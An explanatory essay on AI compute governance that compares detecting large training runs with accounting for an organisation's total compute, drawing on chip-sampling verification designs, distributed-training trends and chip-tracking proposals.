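# Accounting for all of an organisation's AI compute compared with detecting only its large training runs

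## Per-run thresholds and organisation-wide budgets

Compute limits cap the amount of computation a developer may use for artificial intelligence, or attach duties to computation above a set amount. They appear in enacted law and in proposals for international agreements, mainly because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A limit can apply to each training run separately, or to everything that one organisation computes over a month or a year. An inspector enforcing a per-run limit looks for any run that is too large, while one enforcing an organisation-wide limit may need to know how many chips the organisation uses, how heavily each was used and what the computation was for. People who compare the two often assume that looking for large runs is easier.

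### Units and workloads

"Compute" can mean hardware, above all the specialised chips in data centres, or the quantity of arithmetic that those chips carry out. Researchers measure the quantity in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the quantity to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Limits on training apply to the total number of FLOP.

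Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Real jobs run below a chip's peak speed, and the share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that ties these quantities together in order to estimate what training runs cost. Without the price term it reads:

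chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

If pre-training utilisation is 15% to 35%, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes between 8 million and 19 million chip-hours on H100s. At 30%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish it in 39 days. An inspector who knows only the chip-hours can therefore estimate the FLOP to within a factor of about 2.3.

A developer uses its chips for training, inference and experiments. Training sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by exposing the model to data. It begins with pre-training on a very large and varied dataset, historically the step that uses the most compute, and continues with fine-tuning on narrower material. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. One request uses very little compute, but the total over hundreds of millions of users can exceed the compute used for training. Experiments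 are mostly smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before they commit to a final run. These categories overlap. For example, developers also use inference to generate synthetic training data, which involves much the same arithmetic as answering a paying customer's request.

The largest developers' computing capacity is now large compared with the training runs covered by any legal threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. At 30% utilisation, this whole fleet would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over five hours, and about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in a year.

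### Limits on single runs

A per-run threshold is a limit or duty that applies to any single training run above a stated number of FLOP. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, regards such a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model, and the EU AI Act uses one this way. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has additional obligations, and the European Commission can amend the figure as technology changes. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations under Executive Order 14110 until President Trump revoked the order. A threshold can also serve as a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would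 use FLOP thresholds to limit the scale of training. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips, so enforcing this limit would also require a record of hardware.

How much of a model's history counts towards a threshold depends on how training compute is defined. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. The count under the EU Act is cumulative and includes fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work meant to improve the model before release, so the EU threshold is only loosely a per-run threshold.

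A developer that wants to stay under a ceiling could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save the weights, and start what it calls a new run from them. A rule that counts only the last run would miss the compute used in the first. A cumulative count would include both runs, if the inspector can connect them. Neither method would add up compute that the developer divides among separate models, such as twenty mid-sized runs that each test one change to the training method.

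Heim still gives several practical reasons to prefer a threshold on training. Developers plan large runs carefully and can calculate the FLOP in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, so a duty can take effect before training begins. Cost rises roughly with FLOP, so a threshold leaves out start-ups and university groups. A cloud provider can also detect use above the threshold from aggregate records, without seeing the model or the data. With a budget, it is less obvious when to act, because an ordinary job can push the running total past the ceiling.

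### Limits on a whole organisation

An organisation-wide budget is a ceiling on the compute one organisation may use over a period, summed over all its sites and jobs. The sum has to include all the compute the organisation uses, whoever owns the hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Google DeepMind uses only part of its parent company's chips.

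An organisation-wide budget can cover total use or only training. A total-use budget counts all compute, so an inspector can in principle meter the chips and add up the readings without knowing what each job was. A training-only budget counts training or research but not serving users, so someone has to classify each job. For OpenAI, this classification would determine how a large amount of compute is treated, since Epoch AI reports that the company split its 2025 use roughly evenly between research and inference.

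In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof, who is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable but wants the instruments worked out, proposes a training-only budget. It combines a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion. A total-use budget would be simpler to meter, but it would hold back serving existing models as much as developing new ones, an objection the post makes to moratoriums on data centres.

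A budget that covers only training is most vulnerable to misclassification of compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead sets a minimum share of compute for outside customers (70%, for example) and another for safety research that the company publishes. Its staff point out that a developer could have an outside company generate training data with the developer's own model and send the data back, which would be classified as serving a customer. They propose that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, with auditors inside the company to check. A version with 80% for customers and 20% for research appears in Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

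The main reason to accept these difficulties is that final training runs make up a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of roughly $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. The final-run figure excludes the "derisking" runs that prepare for a final run, although an inspector might well count some of those as large runs.

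Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu repeat the calculation for them. They found a share of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but they consider this too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

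These are shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on them tends to yield fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If OpenAI's other research work had half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would still account for only about 18% of its research FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending. The figures cover only three companies and stop in 2025. But the companies differ in country, business model and size (OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others), and all three used most of their research compute for work other than final runs.

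A per-run rule covers an experiment only if that experiment exceeds the threshold. This matters because developers use experiments to find better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, achieve what took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. felipecalerof's central complaint about limits on training runs is that they restrain the size of the next model while the research that makes each FLOP more valuable continues. Regulators could lower the threshold over time, but that would bring in smaller developers and smaller clusters, which would remove part of the rule's appeal.

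### Four verification tasks

Each limit needs someone to check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the checking into four tasks. They write of a "Verifier" and a "Prover"; the plainer words are inspector and operator. The operator first declares its data centres and the large jobs it ran on them. The inspector then has to establish that:

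- declared uses are accurate, meaning that the operator did the training or inference it reported, and did not report one job to conceal another;
- declared uses have the required properties, since an honest report can still describe a job that breaks the rules;
- known data centres have no undeclared large uses;
- no hidden data centres exist, including large collections of chips that the operator has spread over many places.

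If all four statements are true, no large prohibited use can have occurred. An operator who wants to cheat needs to defeat only one check and, if rational, will pick the weakest, so the overall chance of detection is about the same as that check's. The exception is an operator who combines small violations, such as some unreported hours in a known data centre and some in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the threshold for each task at, say, half the amount that the overall rule treats as large.

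By "large" they mean the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Five thousand H100s at 30% utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, so the lower end of their range lies close to the EU threshold. Their tasks therefore fit a per-run threshold with little change. A budget uses the same tasks with a different standard of completeness:

| Task | Per-run threshold | Total-use budget | Training-only budget |
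|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | The size of each large run, and assurance that no other large job conceals one | The quantity of compute; its purpose is irrelevant | The quantity of research compute, and its separation from serving |
| Declared uses have the required properties | Each run is below the ceiling, or meets the duties that apply above it | The sum is below the ceiling | The sum for training and research is below the ceiling |
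| Known data centres have no undeclared large uses | No gap in the record has room for a run above the threshold | All gaps together are smaller than the room left under the ceiling | The same, since any gap could contain research |
| No hidden data centres exist | No hidden cluster could complete such a run | Hidden capacity of every size, added up, is smaller than the room left | The same, since small clusters can run experiments |

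The total-use budget depends least on accurate declarations, because an operator gains nothing by calling research "inference" when both count alike. A training-only budget does not require the inspector to confirm every inference job in detail. Baker and colleagues argue that for a rule on development alone, it can be enough to verify how much compute went to development and how much to other purposes, and then examine the development side. An ownership cap, which limits the capacity an organisation may hold regardless of how it is used, needs only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden data centres.

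### The argument that detection is lighter

The case for detection as the lighter task rests on three premises:

1. A per-run rule lets inspectors ignore clusters too small to host a large run.
2. Large runs leave evidence that is hard to remove.
3. Finding one violation takes less measurement than establishing a total.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on large runs with less work and less intrusion than a limit on an organisation's total compute.

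Much of the argument for ignoring small clusters comes from Baker and colleagues. Checks on small-scale use would extend to weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and they would need more precise methods, because an inspector who relies on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell a small violation from noise. But whether a cluster is too small to matter also depends on how long it runs. A thousand H100s at 30% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 386 days, which is slow but possible. Small clusters may also hold little of the total compute. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the Kokotajlo interview puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that operators could declare. If that is right, an inspector who leaves out the small sites avoids many visits but still has to account for nearly all the chips.

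The premise about evidence rests on the physical scale of AI computing. Thousands of specialised chips need buildings, power and cooling, and many employees know about them, whereas an operator can move an algorithm or a dataset on a storage drive. This evidence is good for showing that a data centre exists but much weaker for showing what it did, and Baker and colleagues call the step from the first to the second "a large leap". For a developer with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take the whole fleet a few hours, or a small part of it a few weeks, in buildings that draw power day and night for legitimate reasons.

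An inspector can prove a breach of either rule from partial records. One oversized run breaches a per-run threshold. A partial count understates an organisation's total, but it still proves a breach of the budget if, for example, three data centres alone exceed the ceiling. Proving compliance is harder under both rules. To show that no large run took place, the inspector must have covered every place where one could have run, and must know that the declared jobs explain enough of the chips' work to leave no room for another. Baker and colleagues rely on this kind of compute accounting even though they set out to verify only large uses. The premise that a per-run threshold needs less complete measurement than a budget therefore holds for compliance only if a record too coarse to support a total can still rule out a gap the size of one prohibited run.

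## Detecting one large training run

Whether a coarse record can rule out a prohibited run depends on how large that run would be beside everything else the organisation computes.

### The size of the target

Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. At 40% utilisation, the run needs:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million H100-days

This is about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A developer could also use 290,000 for ten days, or about 8,000 for a year.

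Few organisations have 29,000 H100s, but the leading developers have many times that number. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents and the capacity of the largest data centres at about 300,000. The run would use a tenth of one such data centre for 100 days, or 1.7% of the fleet that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Some developers have already completed larger runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, which implies that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

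### Declared and undeclared runs

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, separates three tasks that "detecting large runs" can mean: checking the size of a run the developer has declared, showing that the developer left no run undeclared, and doing both at once.

When a developer declares a training run, the regulator only needs to establish its size. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates made from different inputs. The first uses the hardware's chip-hours and utilisation. The second uses the model, usually with the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A third can use energy consumption. Even when the developer reports honestly, the hardware and model estimates can differ by a factor of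 two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap were between two and ten, the regulator could not easily tell an error from a false report. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so false figures would pass the check if they agreed with one another.

Cloud providers' records are more independent than the developer's own. Providers already log which chips a customer rented and for how long, so that they can bill for them. These records give an upper limit on the size of a run, but they are less useful when the developer and the provider belong to the same company.

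None of these checks shows that the developer declared everything. To check that, a regulator has to start from the hardware and identify who could have carried out a large run. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules, and keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Both measures would identify only which organisations are capable of a large run.

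The list may also be too short. In one precedent, the executive order required owners to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The 29,000 H100s in the example peak at 2.9 × 10^19, so their owner could have reached the order's threshold for training runs without having to report the cluster. The order also required developers to report the run itself, but if the developer had failed to do so, the cluster reports would not have revealed the omission.

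Some methods serve both purposes. Employees with whistleblower protection can report runs that a developer understated or left out. A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since performance rises fairly predictably with compute. This estimate is rough because better algorithms let newer models reach the same scores with less compute. It also requires access to the model, so it would not help with one the developer keeps secret. The most thorough option that Erben and colleagues describe combines records on the chips, inspections, and supply-chain controls.

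### Shavit's design

That option comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody has used a large number of specialised AI chips for a run that breaks agreed rules. The design works as follows:

1. Authorities follow every AI chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a register.
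2. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory. The firmware also computes a hash of this snapshot, a short code that in practice only the same data can reproduce, and stores the hash where the operator cannot change it.
3. For every training run, the operator keeps a record of the settings, the data in the order used, and the weights at intermediate stages.
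4. An inspector picks chips at random from the register, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator must produce the training record that explains it. The two sides test the record on a cluster that both trust, by re-running parts of the training. The inspector can then establish how much compute the run had used and whether it followed the rules.

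A large model does not fit on one chip, so a snapshot holds only a piece of it. That piece results from one particular sequence of data and settings, and even a coarse description of the weights has an enormous number of possible values. Shavit considers it plausible, though not proven, that an operator could not find a second believable record that produces the same piece. The design also requires every run to start from random weights that can be reproduced from a short recorded number. Continuing a run from saved weights under a new name would break this requirement.

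### How many snapshots an inspector needs

Suppose an organisation has C chips and n of them work on the prohibited run. An inspector obtains s snapshots, each from a random chip at a random moment while the run lasts. One snapshot misses the run with probability 1 − n/C, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − n/C)^s. Therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − n/C)^s

If the training run uses 29,000 of 1,000,000 chips, n/C is 0.029 and the chance that s snapshots all miss the run is 0.971^s. For a 95% chance of detection, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives s = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.971, or about 102 snapshots. Taking 157 would raise the chance of detection to 99%.

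When n/C is small, the number of snapshots needed for 95% is close to 3C/n. The effort rises in proportion as the target shrinks:

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of a million chips | Snapshots for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.03% | about 10,000 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 2.9% | about 100 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 14.5% | about 20 |

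The chance of detecting a training run depends little on whether the developer uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. With a third of the chips, each snapshot is a third as likely to come from the run, but the run lasts three times as long, so an inspector who takes one snapshot a day collects three times as many.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to detect a training run. If a chip logs a snapshot about once every ten days, a chip that worked on the run throughout a 30-day monitoring period has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one relevant snapshot. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, an inspector would have to examine about 60 chips a year out of 100,000, or about 6,000 out of 10 million. Detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, if the world had 10 million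 chips each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers are the best support for the view that detecting a large training run is easier than accounting for all compute. An inspector could examine a hundred chips and learn something reliable about one large run without measuring how much the other 999,900 were used.

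However, sampling a chip from the run does not always prove a breach, because a snapshot shows only how much training the model had received up to that moment. If the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the run had reached 6 × 10^25, it was still lawful when the snapshot was taken. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers runs that reach at least twice the ceiling. An inspector who wants to catch smaller breaches can set the sampling threshold at half the ceiling. An undeclared run is easier to expose, because the operator must produce a record of it even if the snapshot is from early in the run.

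The operator has much more work than the inspector. In the example, about 97 of every 100 snapshots come from chips doing something else, and the operator has to explain those as well. Without a matching record, an inspector cannot tell whether a piece of a model comes from a large run or a small one. Shavit therefore requires records for every training run, large or small, that a sampled chip took part in. Since the operator does not know which chips the inspector will pick, it has to keep records for all of them. A per-run threshold enforced this way leaves the inspector with much less to examine, but the operator must keep much the same training records as under an organisation-wide budget.

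### What the result assumes

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips, takes reliable snapshots, and classifies them correctly. A partial failure lowers the chance of detection moderately. If half of the 29,000 chips are missing from the list, or half of the snapshots from the run are unusable, the chance of finding the run with 100 snapshots is about 77%. If all 29,000 chips are missing, the chance is zero, however many snapshots the inspector takes.

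Detecting a large training run requires a complete list of AI chips, and so does an organisation-wide compute budget, which weakens the case that detection is the easier task. Shavit thinks governments could compile the list, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Inspectors could count each factory's output and hold every later owner responsible for missing chips. Finding chips that were never listed is a separate problem.

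Reliable snapshots need firmware that the owner cannot alter. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The stock has since grown into the millions, so any retrofit would have to cover far more chips.

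The assumption about classification may be the hardest to meet. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the operator lets the inspector monitor. There was also no proven method for confirming that a training record really produced a snapshot. The existing methods were rules of thumb, and researchers had already constructed false records that passed an early version of them.

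Shavit presented the design as a list of open problems, and many of them remain unsolved. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the required technology "is not available yet". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft agreement between the United States and China. They thought a register of chips and their owners was feasible within a year, and tamper-evident chips within one to five years. They also thought engineers could design and test a secure processor in less than two years, then fit it beside an existing chip inside a tamper-proof case. Such a processor could save the memory snapshots that Shavit's design needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that until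 the missing technology is ready, physical inspections can often take its place, if governments admit the inspectors.

### Training across several data centres

The case for ignoring small clusters assumes that a large run needs one large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that could make that assumption false: large companies can train one model across several of their own data centres, and communities can pool their chips over the internet.

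Companies have begun to spread training runs over several buildings or sites. According to Epoch AI, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of the data. The sites combine their results before the next training step, so they need very fast links.

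Epoch AI also modelled a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. The connections would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days and add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because they are simpler to run.

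Dispersing a run this way only slightly weakens the premise that large runs leave evidence. Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, and an inspector could easily find them. However, the inspector would have to add up the computation done at all the sites, because checking each site separately could miss a run that they shared. Shavit's sampling method can account for this if all the chips are on one list. When several companies contribute to a run, the inspector has to treat them as a single operator, which increases C. Finding 29,000 H100s among the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents with 95% probability would take about 1,600 snapshots.

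The premise that inspectors can ignore small clusters is weaker. Scher and Thiergart recommend excluding facilities that cannot support a large run, to spare people who pose little risk, but they warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might together complete one. Six such clusters would be enough for the 10^26 FLOP example. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres as long as such runs are legal. A ban would give a determined state a reason to disperse them, and inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The exclusion is therefore safer when runs above a threshold only have to be reported than when they are banned and a government has a strong motive to break the ban.

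### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the method companies use between their own sites. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each participant train a copy of the model alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes.

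In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest training run of this kind. It produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave without approval, although the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time and compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. It scored lower on several other tests. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the method reduces quality.

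Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, using the approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. This may not be the record for compute in a training run over the internet, since Epoch AI had put the largest earlier ones at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The model apparently still held the record for number of parameters in July 2026, when the Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) described it as the record. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, one two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in the example, and one twentieth of the EU threshold. The gap to the newest frontier models is probably wider, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year.

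Internet runs have grown faster, by about twentyfold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen before 2030, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

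Internet training is much closer to a fixed threshold than to the frontier, however. If runs grew twentyfold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about one year and 10^26 FLOP in less than two, though growth may well slow before then. An inspector enforcing a fixed threshold would therefore have to monitor the absolute size of these runs, and could not rely on their staying behind the frontier.

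Dispersed training also wastes compute. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments with up to eight participants that a run with 10,000 would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Matching a centralised run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 174,000 H100s for 100 days, which gives an inspector more to find. But this is a long extrapolation, and better methods could reduce the extra compute needed.

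Training methods that exchange less data also weaken one proposal for ruling out a large training run without reading any logs. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer text requests but could not share training updates quickly enough for a large run. If the updates can be made smaller, the outside connections must be slower, which interferes more with permitted work such as generating video.

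### Evidence from a dispersed run

The training runs completed over the internet so far were public, so they do not show whether a secret run would stay secret. The organisers of Covenant-72B coordinated participants through a blockchain and had them exchange updates through a commercial cloud storage service, in locations that every participant could see. Inspectors' concern is that an operator might divide a prohibited run among many sites, each too small to attract attention.

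MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that others would still notice a training run spread across many small sites. MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 16 H100s per site, the example's 29,000 would occupy about 1,800 sites, and MIRI expects a frontier-scale run to occupy tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site for installation and repairs, and the agreement would protect and reward anyone who reported the operation. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites, and evidence at one might lead them to the rest. Governments would already have located most existing chips when the agreement took effect, leaving few for a secret network.

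MIRI has also closed a gap in its own definition. After building a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger dispersed runs, it added a memory limit, so owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run on unregistered hardware and means the run needs five times as many sites.

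The argument about people is more convincing because it depends least on the simulation. Each additional site or technician is another way the secret could get out, and better training algorithms do not change this much. The estimates of cost and number of sites are less certain because MIRI published them in a summary before the full report, and because they concern larger runs than anyone has attempted in this way.

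MIRI's case also depends heavily on the agreement itself, under which governments would already have located most chips and required registration of every cluster above 16 H100s. This is the main reason a large run would still leave evidence if it were dispersed across small clusters. Governments could not then ignore a cluster just because it was too small to host a large run. Without such a register, inspectors who watch only large data centres can enforce a compute threshold only while it is higher than dispersed networks can reach. The known public networks are at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, still below both the EU threshold and the 10^26 FLOP in the example.

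## Counting every chip an organisation holds

A register of chips has to be complete when it opens and stay complete as organisations buy, move, rent and discard hardware. A complete inventory for a single organisation lists every AI chip it owns or uses, with each chip's model, serial number and location, and the dates when its location or user changed.

### What an inventory records

Inspectors can check an inventory with simple arithmetic:

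chips at the end of a period = chips at the start + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped

Suppose an organisation began the year with 100,000 chips, received 30,000, sold 5,000 and scrapped 2,000. It should have 123,000. If inspectors find only 121,500, the organisation has to explain what happened to the other 1,500. To keep the sum correct, someone has to record six events:

| Event | What the record should show | How a chip can drop out |
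|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Model and serial number of each finished chip | A factory leaves part of its output off the list |
| Sale | The buyer and every intermediary | A shell company resells the chips |
| Installation | The site, and the date the chip began work | Chips sit in a warehouse or with a server builder |
| Transfer | The new owner, tenant or site | The old holder reports the move and the new holder does not |
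| Failure | The date, and where the broken chip went | The owner reports a working chip as broken |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | The owner sells the chip instead |

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so two careful inspectors who count the chips in the same hall should get the same answer. They could not expect to agree if they had to estimate FLOP from utilisation. The main remaining error is omitting chips that were never listed, or that were taken off the list while still in use.

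An operator can also hide a missing chip by putting something else in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, were used to replace servers already shipped illegally to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers would have found nothing missing, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering.

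### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count when they are made. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that other parts of the supply chain are similarly concentrated. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that these chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. Inspectors who count chips at the factory, as Shavit proposed, could therefore check their total against the memory and packaging used.

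Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think such tracking would be enough to keep new chips under control. If it failed, governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. The two researchers consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present because it would have to be so large and complex. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that could stop a tracking scheme much sooner.

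Once a chip leaves the factory, the number of companies involved grows quickly. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors. Distributors, only a few of which are large, sell on to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail through this network. They suggest tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records, but rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

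The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. These show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it still has. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres with a special authorisation must keep them, and they must also report twice a year.

For chips already sold, inspectors therefore need evidence of where each one is now. Avellar and Grunewald describe three ways to get it:

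- Inspectors visit a site and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the declared list.
- They ask the owner to return particular chips at short notice, which an owner who has passed them on cannot easily do.
- A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

The timing method costs little and can run continuously, but it gives little information about chips in transit or storage. All three methods also work only for chips that somebody has already listed. An inspector cannot request the return of a chip whose serial number is unknown.

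### What public sources show today

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and its catalogue of large data centres gave the location of 15%.

These figures almost certainly refer to H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's 5 million or so H100-equivalents are roughly 25% of the world's computing capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million in the same unit. A register would list a different number of items. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, while an older Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.3. Epoch AI also compares chips at 8-bit precision, not the 16-bit precision used for the training calculations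 above, so converting its figures into FLOP is approximate. (The 15.7 million happens to match Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the entire world stock, but it measures only the part with a known owner.)

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a particular company, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to other owners. Many of these other owners are businesses that operate openly. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius, projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that run their own models, and national laboratories. A legal duty to declare would reach most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million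 unaccounted for.

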